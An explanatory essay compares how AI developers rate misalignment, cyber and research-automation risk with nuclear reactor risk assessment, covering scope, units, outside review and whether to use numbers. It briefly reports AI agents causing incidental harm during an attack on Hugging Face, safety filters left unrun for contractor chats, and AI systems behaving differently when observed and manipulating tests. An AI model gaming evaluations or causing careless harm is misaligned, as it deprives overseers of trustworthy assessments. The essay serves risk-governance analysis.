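Some models are never released but still pose risks inside the company. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if it poses much greater misalignment or research-automation risks than earlier models, or if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The August report covers the unreleased Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks from developing and storing models as well as from using them. A measure that covered only public products would miss these risks, much as CDF misses accidents in the fuel pool.

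The date matters as well. Anthropic's August report describes the situation on 15 July, before it released Claude Opus 5.

A misalignment rating also leaves out many ways a model can do harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) excluded honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Mowshowitz objects that in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents caused a lot of incidental harm while pursuing other aims. He also finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main risks. His objection about incidental harm is a good one, because a "low" rating for deliberate sabotage would be little comfort if accidents from carelessness were more common.

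Even a risk measure with a complete scope assumes that the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap applied to contractors, so it doesn't show that the public could get around the filters, but it does show that a developer can have a safeguard without running it everywhere. Similarly, when NRC counted FLEX, the calculated benefit depended on the chance that staff could connect the equipment.

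### Per model, per year or per chat

| Measure | What one result refers to |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind levels | One model |
| Anthropic's misalignment rating | All covered models together, with no stated period |
| Future of Life Institute grade | One company |
| Anterola and colleagues' estimate | All attackers worldwide in one year |
| SB 53 threshold | One incident |
| Simulated network attack | One attempt with a fixed token budget |

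Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, but they acknowledge that the estimate is an annual total while the threshold applies to a single incident. Most of their total comes from many small frauds, none of which would reach the threshold, just as many small leaks don't count as one large release.

A rate per chat can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in every million chats. It would miss 133 over 133 million chats, and about 13 at a company with a tenth as many chats. The public needs the total as well as the rate, for the same reason that people living near a reactor care about its risk per year.

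Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to having a time unit. One way to cross it is for automation to double the speed of AI progress. If models normally improve by an effective factor of 9 in a year, doubling the speed means a factor of 81 in a year, the progress of two ordinary years. The comparison rate must come from at least three generations of models developed without much AI help. Companies' results would be comparable only if they all used the same baseline.

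The choice of measure also affects how far apart two AI models appear. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. On a general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he estimates is about a month of progress.

### Who checked the result

Outside checks of AI risk ratings exist but are uneven. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR published both the original review and an updated version. Findings like this help readers separate whether a rating is right from whether the evidence justifies it.

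Anthropic commits to a full outside review only if a report covers a model past its automated research threshold and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request one, but Mowshowitz reports that it did not for the August report. METR did a narrower check, testing Claude Fable 5.1 before its September release, and its results agreed with Anthropic's assessment of automated research.

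Google DeepMind (2025) says it makes its own explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the 2026 version of the framework an improvement but still criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Peer reviewers of a PSA can check it against a common standard, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that AI risk reviews have no well-established organisations or procedures. Two reviewers of the same AI risk assessment could therefore apply quite different tests.

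The Future of Life Institute is independent of the companies it grades, but its grades depend on what they disclose. It attributes OpenAI's lead in risk assessment to a broader set of tests and varied outside testers. Grading this way rewards a company for looking for problems, which is worthwhile, but doesn't measure how many problems there are.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

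Nuclear analysts disagree about how to model accidents, but they rely on the same physics. Decay heat boils water at a known rate, and zirconium reacts with steam in the same way at every plant. AI developers have no comparable equations for the chance that an AI model will deceive them or that a criminal will succeed with its help.

There is also much less data on AI risks than on reactor failures. Reactors run for decades, and many share designs, so owners can count how often a pump fails. Anthropic published safety documents for Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so by the time anyone has a year of experience with one model, most of its users have probably moved to a newer one. Cybercrime is an exception. American authorities received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, so researchers can at least estimate how much harm happens without advanced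 AI.

AI systems are also harder to test than equipment such as diesel generators, because they can behave differently when they are being observed. Anthropic warns that they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, also adapt to safeguards. And since millions of people can use copies of one model, a single flaw can appear everywhere at once, more like a common-cause failure than an independent failure at one plant.

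### Arguments for and against numbers

Anterola and colleagues argue that expected harm gives companies a common unit, which capability levels do not. A numerical model also shows what needs to be measured. They estimate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of that under public access to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. The percentage is unreliable because its inputs are, but the calculation shows that an auditor should measure how often attackers get past identity checks, filters and monitoring. Incidents can also be evidence against a numerical estimate, which they rarely are against a rating of "low".

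The argument against using numbers is that they can make guesses look like measurements. Mowshowitz accepts that total risk equals the sum of expected harms but doesn't know how anyone could calculate or use that sum. Similarly, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In nuclear regulation, the Commission adopted a number too early when it set 10⁻⁶ for large releases in 1986, though nobody could then define a large release.

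The objections seem strongest for misalignment, which has no baseline, and weakest for cybercrime, where reported losses and victim surveys provide one. Climate scientists already define words by ranges of probability instead of exact figures. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 10 per cent. If AI developers gave a range and a time period for "low" and "very low", readers could compare two companies' ratings, or one company's ratings from year to year, even if the ranges were wide.
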